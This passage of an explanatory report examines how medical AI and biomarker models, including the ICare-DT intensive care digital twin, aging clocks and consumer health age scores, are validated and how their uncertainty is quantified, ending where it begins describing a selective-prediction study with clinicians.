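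QUMPHY's researchers suspect the calibration and test patients were too different. Chance could also be responsible, because the 16,200 calibration recordings came from only 45 people. If all of one person's recordings had similar errors, the coverage of a 68% range would vary by about seven percentage points between groups of 45. The estimates were also weak for new patients, with an average error of about 12.4 mmHg in systolic pressure, compared with 14.9 mmHg for predicting the median for everyone.

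The most encouraging result comes from Donahue, Djuraskovic and Shah (2026), who used several video cameras to estimate how people walk, with a model that calculates its own confidence intervals. They checked the intervals in 68 people against an instrumented walkway and a standard system that tracks markers on the body. The calibration error was generally below 0.1, and errors were larger where the intervals were wider. For joint angles, however, they first corrected the model's bias, which required the reference measurements.

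A comparable check for cardiac output would need a reference that does not depend on the pressure wave. The Seoul data may include a small set of such measurements, since Lee and colleagues list 64 operations with the Vigilance II, a monitor that uses a thermodilution catheter. Thermodilution has errors too, but they are smaller and less likely to match the network's.

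## A digital twin of intensive care patients judged by its forecasts

A better instrument could in principle settle a dispute about cardiac output, because it is a physical quantity, but some models describe a patient with numbers that no instrument could measure. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a digital twin that condenses an intensive care patient's record into 64 numbers, called the patient state. Training sets these numbers to whatever values help the model predict. None of them stands for blood volume or kidney function, and a copy of the model trained from different random weights would probably give the same patient different numbers. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the 37th number is correct or what its error range should be.

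The forecasts the model makes from the state can be tested. If the model gives a 20% chance that a patient's heart rate will rise above a set level within six hours, the monitor will show whether it rose. For a yes-or-no event, the probability expresses the uncertainty, so testing the forecasts also tests the uncertainty.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Such a test needs a score that forecasters cannot expect to improve by misstating their beliefs. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a 20% chance of dying. The table shows her expected penalty under three scores for different stated probabilities. Lower is better.

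| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 0.545 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.170 | 0.526 | 0.38 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not. If the doctor believes the risk is 20% and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64 one time in five and 0.2² = 0.04 the other four times, an average of 0.160. Someone who believes *p* and states *q* expects *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The doctor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she states what she believes. The log score, which was also used to train the network for insulin sensitivity, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Its expected value is also lowest when she is honest.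 Absolute error, the size of the difference between forecast and outcome, would be lowest on average if she stated 0%.

Statisticians call the Brier and log scores strictly proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Counting how often forecasts fall on the correct side of 50% is weaker because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it gives the same score to forecasts on the same side, such as 5% and 45%.

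These scores mean little for one patient. If the patient dies, an unjustified 90% forecast of death scores better than a well-founded 20% forecast, so researchers compare average scores over many patients. Even with unlimited data, two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

### What counts as a digital twin

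The US National Academies define a digital twin as a model of a particular patient or system that is updated with data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 of 149 published studies of healthcare twins met the full definition. The Academies also call for verification (checking that the code solves the model's equations correctly), validation (checking the model against reality) and uncertainty quantification. Only two of the 149 studies mentioned all three by name.

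This figure counts uses of a term, although Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that verification of any kind is rarely reported. Tudor and colleagues add that about two-thirds of the studies dealt with uncertainty or validation in some way. Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues (2026) support a milder version of the complaint. In *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales*, they reviewed 44 publications and found that tests on outside data were uncommon and prospective tests rare.

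### Does the forecast use the patient's new data?

Li and colleagues trained five copies of ICare-DT on 140,473 stays from a US intensive care database. The model takes an hourly record of 41 physiological measurements and 120 treatments, along with age, sex, height and weight. Every hour, it computes a new state from the record so far, without retraining. It then forecasts four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood oxygen. For each one, it gives the probabilities that the first event in the next 48 hours will be the vital sign crossing the training patients' average, the patient leaving the unit alive, or the patient dying. Crossing an average happens often and can be timed from hourly measurements, though it is not a medical emergency.

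To test whether updating helps, the team compared an earlier and a later forecast of the same period. For example, the model forecast hours 13 to 18 of the stay at hour 6 and again at hour 12. The team made this comparison for four vital signs and three pairs of forecast times. Updating raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations, by 0.073 to 0.153.

A later forecast is also closer to the event, so it could be more accurate even if the model ignored the new measurements. The team therefore compared the updated forecast with three controls.

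| Control | Explanation it tests | AUROC lead of the updated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the hour-6 values and mark them as unmeasured | The gain comes only from forecasting closer to the event | 0.080 to 0.146 |
| Insert the later hours of another patient whose state at hour 6 was the most similar | Any plausible new hours would help as much | 0.111 to 0.185 |
| Use only the patient's last measured value, with no model | The forecast is no better than the latest reading | 0.010 to 0.085 |

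The lead over the last measured value comes from the test patients. The other two come from validation patients, whose records the team also used to choose the final versions of the model.

The control with repeated values contains the same information as the hour-6 forecast but did worse in every setting, by 0.006 to 0.036, probably because the model had never encountered unchanging vital signs in training. This disadvantage explains only part of the lead over the control.

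The comparison with another patient is easy to overrate, because a patient whose heart rate is high now will probably still have a high one in a few hours, so the right patient's latest reading is useful by itself. Without a model, that reading beat the other patient's latest reading by 0.115 to 0.188, about the same as the model's margin. The model's margin was not significantly larger in any setting and was significantly smaller in two. Li and colleagues conclude that they have not shown that the model uses anything in the new hours beyond the last measured value.

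The model beat the last measured value in 11 of the 12 settings, but it could have done so by combining that value with information from the first six hours. The result doesn't prove that the other new data are useless either. According to the team's analysis, the two leads could differ even if the latest reading were the only new information the model used.

Gradient-boosted trees, a standard model that adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, forecast better than ICare-DT. Given the same hours, their median AUROC was 0.012 higher. The lead was significant in three of the 12 settings, although the team had not tuned the boosted model. Adding the 64 numbers of ICare-DT's patient state to that model raised its AUROC by a median of 0.004, and no gain was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This is probably the fairest test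 of the patient state, because it checks whether the 64 numbers contain anything that ordinary summaries of the record miss.

The team also applied ICare-DT, without retraining, to a second US database. Updating still helped in eight of nine settings, but the updated forecast was significantly better than the last measured value in only one and worse in two. Li and colleagues had already analyzed the test patients in both databases with earlier versions of the model, and they describe the results as development evidence.

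### A death forecast that was far too low

For 11,498 intensive care stays that lasted beyond hour 48, ICare-DT forecast at that hour the patient's risk of dying in the unit within the next two days. Its AUROC was 0.798, so it ranked the stays fairly well. But its average forecast risk was 0.0023, or about 26 deaths in total, while the observed rate was 0.026, or 294 deaths.

Li and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to the model's design. ICare-DT has no separate forecast of death. Each of its four parts follows one vital sign and counts a death only if it happens before that vital sign crosses the average. If a patient's heart rate climbs above average and the patient then dies, the heart rate part should forecast a crossing rather than a death. The team used the largest of the four death probabilities, which still leaves out many deaths. Some patients' vital signs had also crossed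 an average before hour 48, a situation absent from the training data for the corresponding part of the model. The team does not say how much of the shortfall these reasons explain.

The two proper scores lead to different judgments of this forecast. Giving every patient the observed rate of 2.6% would produce a log score of 0.119, better than the model's 0.138, but the Brier scores are practically tied at 0.025. When a patient dies, a forecast of 0.23% has a log score of 6.1 and a forecast of 2.6% has one of 3.7, while their Brier scores are 0.995 and 0.949. The log score is therefore much better for detecting risk forecasts that are too close to zero.

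The error would matter in patient care. If doctors had wanted an alert for every patient with a risk of at least 3%, ICare-DT would have flagged between 41 and 83 of the 11,498 stays, depending on which of the five copies they used. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) describes adding a constant to the log-odds of every forecast as a common remedy for risks that are too low on average. The ICare-DT team did not recalibrate the forecast, and its attempt to fit a calibration line failed for all five copies.

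The forecasts of vital signs were better calibrated. The average forecast was 91 to 105% of the observed event rate over 6 and 12 hours, but only 68 to 89% over 24 and 48 hours. For breathing rate over 48 hours, the model's log score was 0.682, slightly worse than the 0.679 from forecasting the observed event rate for every patient. Its probabilities were therefore no more useful than a constant, even though its AUROC was 0.66.

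### Treatment effects planted in real records

Azamfirei and colleagues stress that an accurate forecast does not show that a model can predict what a different treatment would do. Intensive care records, like records of insulin doses, can mislead a model because the sickest patients get the most treatment, which can make a helpful drug look harmful. Nobody can check a predicted effect against one patient's record, because it contains only what happened under the treatment that patient received.

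Li and colleagues avoided this problem by adding effects of known size to real records. Their main test used phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure and can slow the heart.

1. Take 140 hours from the records of 400 real patients and replace the actual treatments with simulated doses.
2. Give each simulated patient a hidden trait that determines how strongly the drug changes their heart rate, and shift the heart rate accordingly, by at most 11.25 beats per minute.
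3. Record a new value only in hours when the real record had one.
4. Stop the doses for 36 hours, then simulate what follows both with continuous doses and with none. The difference in average heart rate over the next 12 hours is the patient's true effect.

Suppose the real record shows a heart rate of 92 at 3:00 and no new value at 4:00, and the planted effect is −4 at 3:00 and −6 at 4:00. The altered record then shows 88 at both times, because there is no new measurement to alter at 4:00. Real measurements are often sparse. The recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, but creatinine changed in only 4%, so when an early version wrote new values every hour, a classifier could tell altered records from real ones almost perfectly.

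The final records passed a realism check, with a classifier AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, below the limit of 0.75 set in advance. But when the team raised every heart rate by 15 beats per minute, the check did not detect the change, so passing it is weak evidence that the records are realistic.

The team then used 16 standard methods to predict each patient's effect from the altered records. The table shows some of the results for the first 400 patients. The typical error is in beats per minute and excludes any error that is the same for every patient.

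| Method | Typical error | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Guess zero for everyone | 3.5 | none |
| Boosted trees with treatment as an input | 3.5 | 0.08 |
| Causal Transformer, a neural network for treatment sequences | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Causal forest, a tree method for treatment effects | 3.7 | −0.09 |
| Statistical model with a separate response for each patient | 8.2 | 0.26 |
| Method told the mathematical form of the planted response | 2.8 | 0.58 |

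None of the 16 standard methods did significantly better than guessing zero. The statistical model partly predicted which patients would respond more, but its predictions varied 2.4 times as widely as the true effects. Even with ideal scaling, its correlation of 0.26 with the true effects would make its error only about 3% smaller than that of guessing zero.

The failure could lie in the methods or in the data. All 16 methods had passed an easier test with larger effects, and the one that was given the form of the response did well with the same records, so the records contained useful information. But no patient had received the long, continuous treatment in the question, so every method had to extrapolate. Li and colleagues wanted to repeat the test for treatments that patients had received, but too few patients were comparable. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the two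 explanations.

This test did not include ICare-DT's own treatment predictions. On an older benchmark, an earlier version had an average error of 0.021, compared with 0.213 for comparing treated and untreated patients. But guessing zero had an even lower error, 0.017, because 71% of the true average effects were zero.

Planted effects are also simulated, and real patients may respond differently. In *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, Yu and Sun (2024) used randomized experiments instead of simulated outcomes. They drew biased samples from the experiments to imitate ordinary records, trained 16 methods on those samples and scored the predictions on the full experiments.

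Yu and Sun could rank the methods without knowing anyone's true effect. If a patient's heart rate would be 70 with a drug and 74 without it, and a coin flip decides the treatment, then doubling the outcome, and making it negative if the patient is untreated, gives either +140 or −148. These average to −4, the true effect. One patient's number is useless on its own, but over many patients, the average of (prediction² − 2 × prediction × that number) equals the method's squared error minus a constant that is the same for every method. Guessing zero always scores 0, so a useful method must score below 0. Yu and Sun drew 43,200 samples from 12 datasets, and 62% of the 16 methods' estimates on them were worse than guessing zero, so the difficulty is not limited to planted effects.

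Li and colleagues also built their own method for predicting treatment responses. On simulated patients, its 95% ranges contained the true effect 94% of the time. Before scoring it on the altered records, they ran it on copies with simulated doses but no planted effect, where its predictions should have barely differed between patients. In the three sets of records, those predictions varied 0.43, 0.64 and 1.05 times as much as on the copies with an effect. All three exceeded the limit of 0.25, so the team never scored the method against the true effects. The method may have treated slow drift in a patient's heart rate as a response to the drug. This check doesn't require knowing a true effect, and it caught a fault that the coverage test on simulated patients had missed.

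## Biological age and consumer health age scores

Some people are frail at 60 and others are fit at 80, so years since birth are a poor guide to one person's condition. *Biological aging for the advancement of biogerontology* describes biological age as a person's position along an aging trajectory, independent of the years they have lived. Companies now show the public biological age as a single number, but no instrument measures that position. Vetter, Junge and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging* that the field lacks a consensus on how to define biological aging.

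Researchers estimate biological age from many kinds of measurements. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a review by Cheema, Boztepe and colleagues, covers tests of physical performance and organ function, markers in blood and DNA, and patterns that AI finds in digital data. An aging clock is a model that converts such measurements into an age in years. The age gap is the clock's estimate minus the person's calendar age, and people usually take a positive gap as a sign of fast aging.

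If there were one biological age and every clock measured it well, two clocks would give the same person similar gaps. *Cross-sectional evaluation of cardiovascular biological age using point-of-care ultrasound* compared three clocks in the same people, based on ultrasound, blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The estimated ages correlated at 0.59 to 0.66. But each clock also tracks calendar age, with correlations of 0.74 for ultrasound, 0.89 for blood and 0.61 for ECG, and this alone makes their estimates correlate. The last column of the table gives the correlations after removing the influence of calendar age with the standard formula, (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), where *r* is the correlation between two clocks and *a* and *b* are their correlations with calendar age.

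| Clocks | Correlation between estimated ages | Correlation among people of the same calendar age |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound and blood | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Ultrasound and ECG | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Blood and ECG | 0.59 | 0.12 |

Someone whose ultrasound age is high for their years is therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to have a high blood age. The clocks may be measuring different things, or they may be measuring the same thing with enough noise to lower these correlations.

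### Clocks trained on calendar age

Many developers train biological age clocks to predict calendar age because they know it exactly for everyone in their data. This gives them an error-free reference standard, but nobody needs to estimate calendar age.

Suppose two people are both 50, and one of them has failing kidneys. A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would give 50 for both. The age gap would be zero for everybody, so it would provide no information about health. A less accurate clock might give 49 for the healthy person and 58 for the other. The second person's eight-year gap is useful information, but the training procedure treats it as an error to be reduced.

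A large error doesn't by itself show that someone is aging fast or slowly, because it can also come from laboratory noise or a badly built model. In *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation*, a version of a clock that used only eight blood proteins misestimated age by 11.8 years on average. The researchers call the gap between predicted and actual age a prediction residual, and argue that it can't be interpreted as fast or slow aging until it has been independently linked to health outcomes.

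These clocks also err in a predictable direction. When a person's measurements are ambiguous, the guess with the smallest expected squared error lies between the age the measurements suggest and the average age in the training data. Estimates therefore tend to be too high for young people and too low for old people, a pattern called regression to the mean. If a clock explains 75% of the variation in age, its average estimate rises by only 0.75 years for each year of actual age. With an average age of 50 in the data, typical 30-year-olds would get an estimate of 35 and typical 70-year-olds an estimate of 65, so an older customer of average health would appear younger than they are.

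*Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* found that the age gap, predicted age minus actual age, fell by 0.254 years for each additional year of actual age. The usual correction is to compare each person's gap with the average gap at their age. After this correction, a gap one standard deviation higher was still associated with a 26% higher death rate among 233,672 patients and a 33% higher rate (95% interval 7 to 66%) in a separate group of 1,631.

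Yesil (2026), in *AI Blood Clocks Lack Basic Clinical Validation*, summarizes a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 30 studies of clocks that use blood tests, covering 3.8 million participant records. Of the models trained on calendar age, 80% had no correction for regression to the mean.

A correction from one population may also fail in another. *A 209‐Site DNA Methylation Predictor of Chronological Age* tested a finished clock on 355 people aged 14 to 34 from another study. The clock underestimated the teenagers' ages, whereas regression to the mean would make young people look too old. The clock's average error was 8.2 years for those aged 14 to 18 and 5.7 years for the others.

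### A range around calendar age

A developer can easily attach a prediction interval to a calendar-age clock and check its coverage against dates of birth. Yesil summarizes 25 studies of such clocks, and the median of their average errors was 6.5 years. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval extends about 16 years either side of the estimate. A customer with an estimate of 52 would get a range of 36 to 68.

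For 95% of customers, that range would contain their calendar age, which they already know, but it would not show where their biological age probably lies. A better predictor of calendar age would narrow the range but make the age gap less informative, and a perfect one would reduce the range to zero.

A 70-year-old customer with an estimate of 52 would be outside the range, which means only that the result is unusual for that age. The range is designed to exclude one person in 20, and a result outside it could be due to good health, chance or a mishandled sample.

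### Clocks trained on deaths

Other developers follow people for years and train a model to predict who dies. They can then express a person's risk as the age at which an average person has the same risk. Suppose the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, as it roughly does in adults. A 50-year-old with 1.5 times the average risk for their age then has the risk of someone 8 × log₂(1.5) = 4.7 years older, so their biological age is 54.7. If the 95% interval for their relative risk is 1.2 to 1.9, the interval for their biological age is 52.1 to 57.4.

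Biological age in this sense is a risk of death expressed as an age, so like any individual risk, it depends on which measurements the model uses. *Proteomic ageing clocks* warns against confusing the prediction of calendar age with the prediction of health. A clock can predict calendar age accurately and have little connection with health, and one trained on illness or deaths may be useful even if it predicts calendar age poorly.

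Vetter and colleagues compared 14 markers of aging with deaths among 1,671 people in Berlin who were 60 to 80 years old at the start. By October 2025, 316 of them had died. An expert panel had chosen the markers for use in trials but had not specified which test or cutoff to use for most of them. For the epigenetic clock on the list, the team chose DunedinPACE. Epigenetic clocks use DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that changes with age and can be measured in a blood sample. DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is aging. A result of 1.1 means 1.1 years of aging per calendar year.

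Six of the 14 markers predicted death after adjustment for age, sex, ancestry and habits such as smoking: DunedinPACE, grip strength, a related measure of muscle weakness, standing balance, a cognitive test and IL-6, a protein involved in inflammation. DunedinPACE was the strongest, but the comparison was uneven because its samples came from a follow-up visit about seven years after most of the other measurements, with only 90 later deaths. DunedinPACE was also the strongest in a joint model that used baseline measurements for every marker. In that model, a result one standard deviation higher was associated with a 40% higher death rate (95% interval 11 to 75%), and no other marker had an interval that excluded zero effect.

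The markers added little to age and sex in predicting death. The joint model of 12 markers had a C-index of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Age and sex alone had a C-index of about 0.66, and adding the 12 markers raised it to 0.70. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the markers may offer limited extra value for predicting an individual's death. The participants were healthier than the general population, which may have weakened the results. They were also all within 20 years of each other in age, which should have made age itself less useful as a predictor.

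The team also tested other epigenetic clocks, including the Horvath and Hannum clocks, which were trained on calendar age. After adjustment, only GrimAge, which was trained to predict mortality, was significantly associated with death.

The review that Yesil summarizes is more favorable to calendar-age clocks. A larger age gap went with a higher death rate in all 14 studies that examined the link, with an increase of 2 to 9% for each year of the gap. If the death rate doubles every eight years, one calendar year raises it by about 9%, so a year of age gap was equivalent to between a quarter of a calendar year and a full one. A customer told that they are five years "older" might therefore have the risk of someone only 14 months older. Checking calibration would reveal such a mismatch, but according to Yesil, 90% of the studies ignored calibration. The reviewers also judged 19 of the 30 models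 to have a high risk of bias.

In the five studies of models trained on health outcomes, the C-index for mortality ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. Without the C-index of age alone in the same people, it is hard to tell how much the blood tests contributed.

Death is a better reference standard than calendar age because it is clearly connected with health and registries record it reliably. It is still an imperfect measure of health, since arthritis or hearing loss can make life much harder without bringing death much closer. Vetter and colleagues note that people now spend more years living with disease, so markers that distinguish healthy from unhealthy aging may be valuable even if they do not predict death. A clock trained on the deaths of people in their seventies may also work poorly for a 30-year-old, whose most likely causes of death are different.

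### The same person sampled twice

An epigenetic clock's result should not change much from one day to the next, whatever the clock measures. Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Solution to Bolster Epigenetic Clock Reliability*, found that six major clocks gave results 3 to 9 years apart for repeated measurements of the same sample. Methylation readings at single DNA sites are noisy, so the team built new versions of the clocks from principal components, which combine many sites that change together. With the new versions, most repeated measurements agreed within one year.

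Averaging over sites can remove laboratory noise, but not real changes in a person's blood from hour to hour. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks*, measured both in 18 clocks. They calculated each clock's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. A reliability of 1 means a repeat test gives each person the same score again, and 0 means the scores are pure noise. All scores were adjusted for calendar age. The table gives the main datasets.

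| Comparison | People | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| Same sample measured twice | 196 | 56–91 |
| Same sample measured twice | 128 | 36–75 |
| Four samples in one day, around a meal | 34 | 18–27 |
| Four samples in one day, around a stressful task | 34 | 18–27 |
| Four samples over a week, at sea level and high altitude | 21 | 19–23 |
| Three samples over two days, around exposure to polluted air | 16 | 19–46 |

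Most clocks had a reliability above 0.9 when a laboratory measured the same sample again. When the same person gave another sample hours or days later, most scored about 0.4 to 0.7, and none reached 0.9. Clocks built from principal components were somewhat more reliable than most. DunedinPACE and GrimAge were among the least reliable, although they had best predicted deaths in Berlin.

Reliability on the same sample did not predict reliability across samples (*r* = 0.02). A strong correlation was unlikely because most clocks scored similarly on the same-sample test. Still, a buyer cannot infer from a laboratory's excellent repeatability that next week's result will be similar.

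The size of the drop is less certain, because reliability depends on how much participants' stable scores differ. Suppose a clock's score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 years in everyone. If people's stable scores have a standard deviation of 6 years, as they might in an older group, the reliability is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.80. Among students whose stable scores have a standard deviation of 3 years, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.50. Sehgal and colleagues took most of their same-sample data from older people and nearly all of their repeat samples from young adults, which may explain part of the drop. The studies also had no comparison groups sampled at the same hours without the meal or stress, so the cause of the changes is unclear. Two members of the team are co-inventors of SystemsAge, one of the clocks that did best.

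The mix of immune cells in blood changes during the day, so Sehgal and colleagues expected that adjusting for it would make the scores more reliable. Instead, reliability fell for nearly every clock. They infer that the mix is part of the biological signal. If so, a score is repeatable partly because it reflects a person's usual mix of immune cells, and repeatability alone cannot show whether that mix is related to aging.

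### Reliability in years

Reliability has no units, but a customer needs to know how many years a result could be off. The conversion takes two steps.

1. Measurement error = spread × √(1 − reliability), where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores in the group.
2. Smallest detectable change = 2.77 × measurement error. The difference between two results has an error √2 times as large as one result, and 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that error, so the multiplier is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77.

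The table assumes a spread of 5 years. The third column gives the 95% range for the person's long-run average score, based only on the one result.

| Reliability | Measurement error (years) | Range around one result | Smallest detectable change (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 | ±2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.70 | 2.7 | ±5.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.40 | 3.9 | ±7.6 | 10.7 |

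Suppose a man takes a biological age test, changes his diet for three months and takes the test again, and his score has fallen by six years. If the test's reliability is 0.95, chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. If it is 0.50, about one in nine people whose bodies had not changed would see a fall at least that large.

The range also shifts if the analyst uses what is known about other people. If a woman's age gap is +6 years and the reliability is 0.50, half of the gap is probably noise, so the best estimate of her long-run gap is +3 years. The 95% credible interval is −1.9 to +7.9, so she may be younger than average for her age on this clock. All of these ranges describe her usual score on one clock, and as with the kidney formulas, that score can be repeatable but consistently wrong.

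Repeated tests can detect smaller changes. If the man gave four samples on different days before the diet and four after it, the smallest detectable change at a reliability of 0.50 would fall from 9.8 to 4.9 years, provided that the daily fluctuations were independent. In a trial that tested 100 people before and after treatment, an average change of about one year would be detectable. A clock that is too imprecise to track one participant can therefore still be good enough for a trial.

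Unreliable clocks can distort results even in trials. Sehgal and colleagues reanalyzed data from eight people on a vegan diet, switching between two laboratory measurements of the same blood samples. With the less reliable clocks, the switch often reversed the direction of the diet's estimated effect. The reanalysis tested only laboratory noise, so it does not show how much more the results would vary with blood drawn on another day.

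*When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* proposes three conditions for believing that a treatment has changed biological age. Clocks built from principal components should respond, as should clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging, and several clocks should change in the same direction. These conditions are sensible, but agreement between clocks is weaker evidence when they all use the same blood sample, because a passing infection could shift several of them the same way.

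### Health ages on watches and rings

On September 9, Apple (2026) announced Health Age, a feature of a redesigned Health app due later that year. It compares a user's measurements with their calendar age, using Apple Watch data such as resting heart rate, sleep, heart rate variability and VO₂ max, a measure of aerobic fitness. Users can add laboratory results, including LDL cholesterol and A1c, a measure of average blood glucose. *Apple's redesigned Health app is available now* (Campbell, 2026) reported a week later that developers could try the app in a test version of iOS 27.2. *Apple Watch just got a major longevity upgrade with Health Age* (Kollat, 2026) describes the redesigned app as a challenge to other wearable makers, including Garmin, Oura and Whoop.

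In its announcement, Apple describes Health Age as "informed by the best available science" but cites no study of its accuracy and mentions no error range. It does cite a study of more than 1,000 people for the watch's heart rate sensor and name the research data it used to develop a daily readiness score. An accurate heart rate sensor is useful for Health Age but does not validate it, because the main uncertainty is in converting heart rate, sleep and fitness into an age.

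The fitness band maker WHOOP (2025) describes its health age score, WHOOP Age, in a white paper. The score combines measurements of sleep, physical activity and fitness, based on research that links them to deaths from any cause. A second figure, Pace of Aging, is meant to show the direction of change. The company reports that WHOOP Age agrees with users' own ratings of their health. This is weak evidence for its accuracy, because people who feel well tend to exercise more, and exercise directly lowers the score. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, offers a Cardiovascular Age that, judging by its name, covers only the heart and blood vessels.

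A score based on published mortality research has to combine risks that different studies may have measured one at a time. Suppose low fitness raises a user's death rate by 40%, a high resting heart rate by 20% and short sleep by 10%. Multiplying these gives 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.85, or 7.1 extra years if the death rate doubles every eight years. But unfit people tend to have high resting heart rates. If heart rate adds nothing once fitness is known, the correct figure is 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54, or 5.0 years. The Berlin results suggest that such overlap is common, since 12 markers together added so little to age and sex. Only a test of the combined score against deaths would show whether a company had allowed for the overlap.

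Wearable devices have an advantage over blood clocks because they collect data every day, and averaging 30 days of independent fluctuations reduces random error by a factor of about five. Averaging does not remove a persistent error. Apple's devices estimate VO₂ max without measuring it in a laboratory. If each unit of VO₂ max changes the death rate by 4%, an estimate that is always 4 units too low would make the user's age score 1.8 years too high every day. A score can also jump when its inputs change, so someone who adds a cholesterol result may see a new Health Age the same day, although nothing in their body has changed.

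*Epigenetic clocks* (2026), an editorial, notes that important questions remain about the reliability of biological age measures in commercial wellness settings. Before showing a range, a company would have to decide what the range should contain.

| What the range should contain | How the company could check it |
|---|---|
| The user's calendar age | Compare the range with the date of birth |
| The score the user would get next month if their health stayed the same | Compare scores a month apart in users with no known change in health |
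| The age at which an average person has the user's risk of death | Follow large groups of users and count deaths |

A range for next month's score would probably be the most useful one for users deciding whether a change of one or two years means anything. It is also the easiest useful range to produce, because the company already has the data. Users might not understand it, a question researchers have tested with other kinds of health estimates.

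Checking the score against deaths takes longer. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people aged 40 die each year, and 10,000 users of that age have a health age of 45. If the score is calibrated, they should die at the rate of 45-year-olds, which gives about 31 deaths a year instead of 20. With 31 deaths expected, chance could produce a count from 20 to 42, so one year of data would barely distinguish a calibrated score from a meaningless one. Five years of data, or five times as many users, would be enough. The company would need death records, and it would have to allow for the fact that people who buy fitness trackers are probably healthier than average, which could make a well-designed score look too high for everyone.

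Such a test would still not show that lowering the score lengthens life. WHOOP Age should improve when a user sleeps and exercises more, because both are among its inputs. But in the studies that link these habits to the risk of death, some people may sleep badly and exercise little because they are already ill. If so, better habits would reduce a user's risk by less than the score suggests, and measuring the difference would take a randomized trial.

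## An experiment that withheld unreliable predictions from clinicians

A health app could withhold an age score when its data are too poor to support one. Researchers call this selective prediction, which means showing a model's output only when it seems reliable enough. In a hospital, clinicians decide the withheld cases without the model's help. They don't have to interpret uncertainty, as they would with a displayed range, but the method relies on the assumption that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as if the model did not exist.

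### Fewer answers, fewer errors

In the simplest version, the model attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, and the system withholds answers below a threshold set by the hospital. Raising the threshold leaves fewer but more accurate answers, as long as the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tried this with a program that diagnosed 546 emergency admissions across 12 diseases. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) used a verification step to choose which predictions to accept.

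| System | Rule | Cases answered | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis | Answer everything | 100% | 87.0% | 71 |
| Emergency diagnosis | Answer at a confidence of 0.70 or more | 49.3% | 98.5% | 4 |
| Orthopedic notes | Answer everything | 100% | 71.5% | about 1,425 |
| Orthopedic notes | Answer if the prediction passes verification | 72.3% | 84.4% | about 564 |

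Clinicians would have to diagnose the other 277 emergency admissions themselves, although the program had diagnosed 210 of them correctly. The cases it answered were also easier than average. Appendicitis accounted for 130 of the 269 cases it answered, and it got all of them right. For the other 11 diseases, it answered only 35% of admissions, with 97% accuracy. An average can therefore hide large differences between groups. Theoretical work by Stanford AI Lab suggests that selective prediction is rarely a good way to close accuracy gaps between groups.

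### Automation bias

Hiding a doubtful prediction makes sense only if clinicians would otherwise follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

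*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Withholding wrong predictions should prevent commission errors, but it also creates more opportunities for omission errors.

### Nine patients, with and without the model

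Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, most of them physicians and the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. In an online survey, each clinician assessed nine of 45 real patients who had been hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have several or none of them. Clinicians rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a diagnosis, and then chose treatments. The reference standard was the average verdict of at least four physicians who had reviewed the patient's record.

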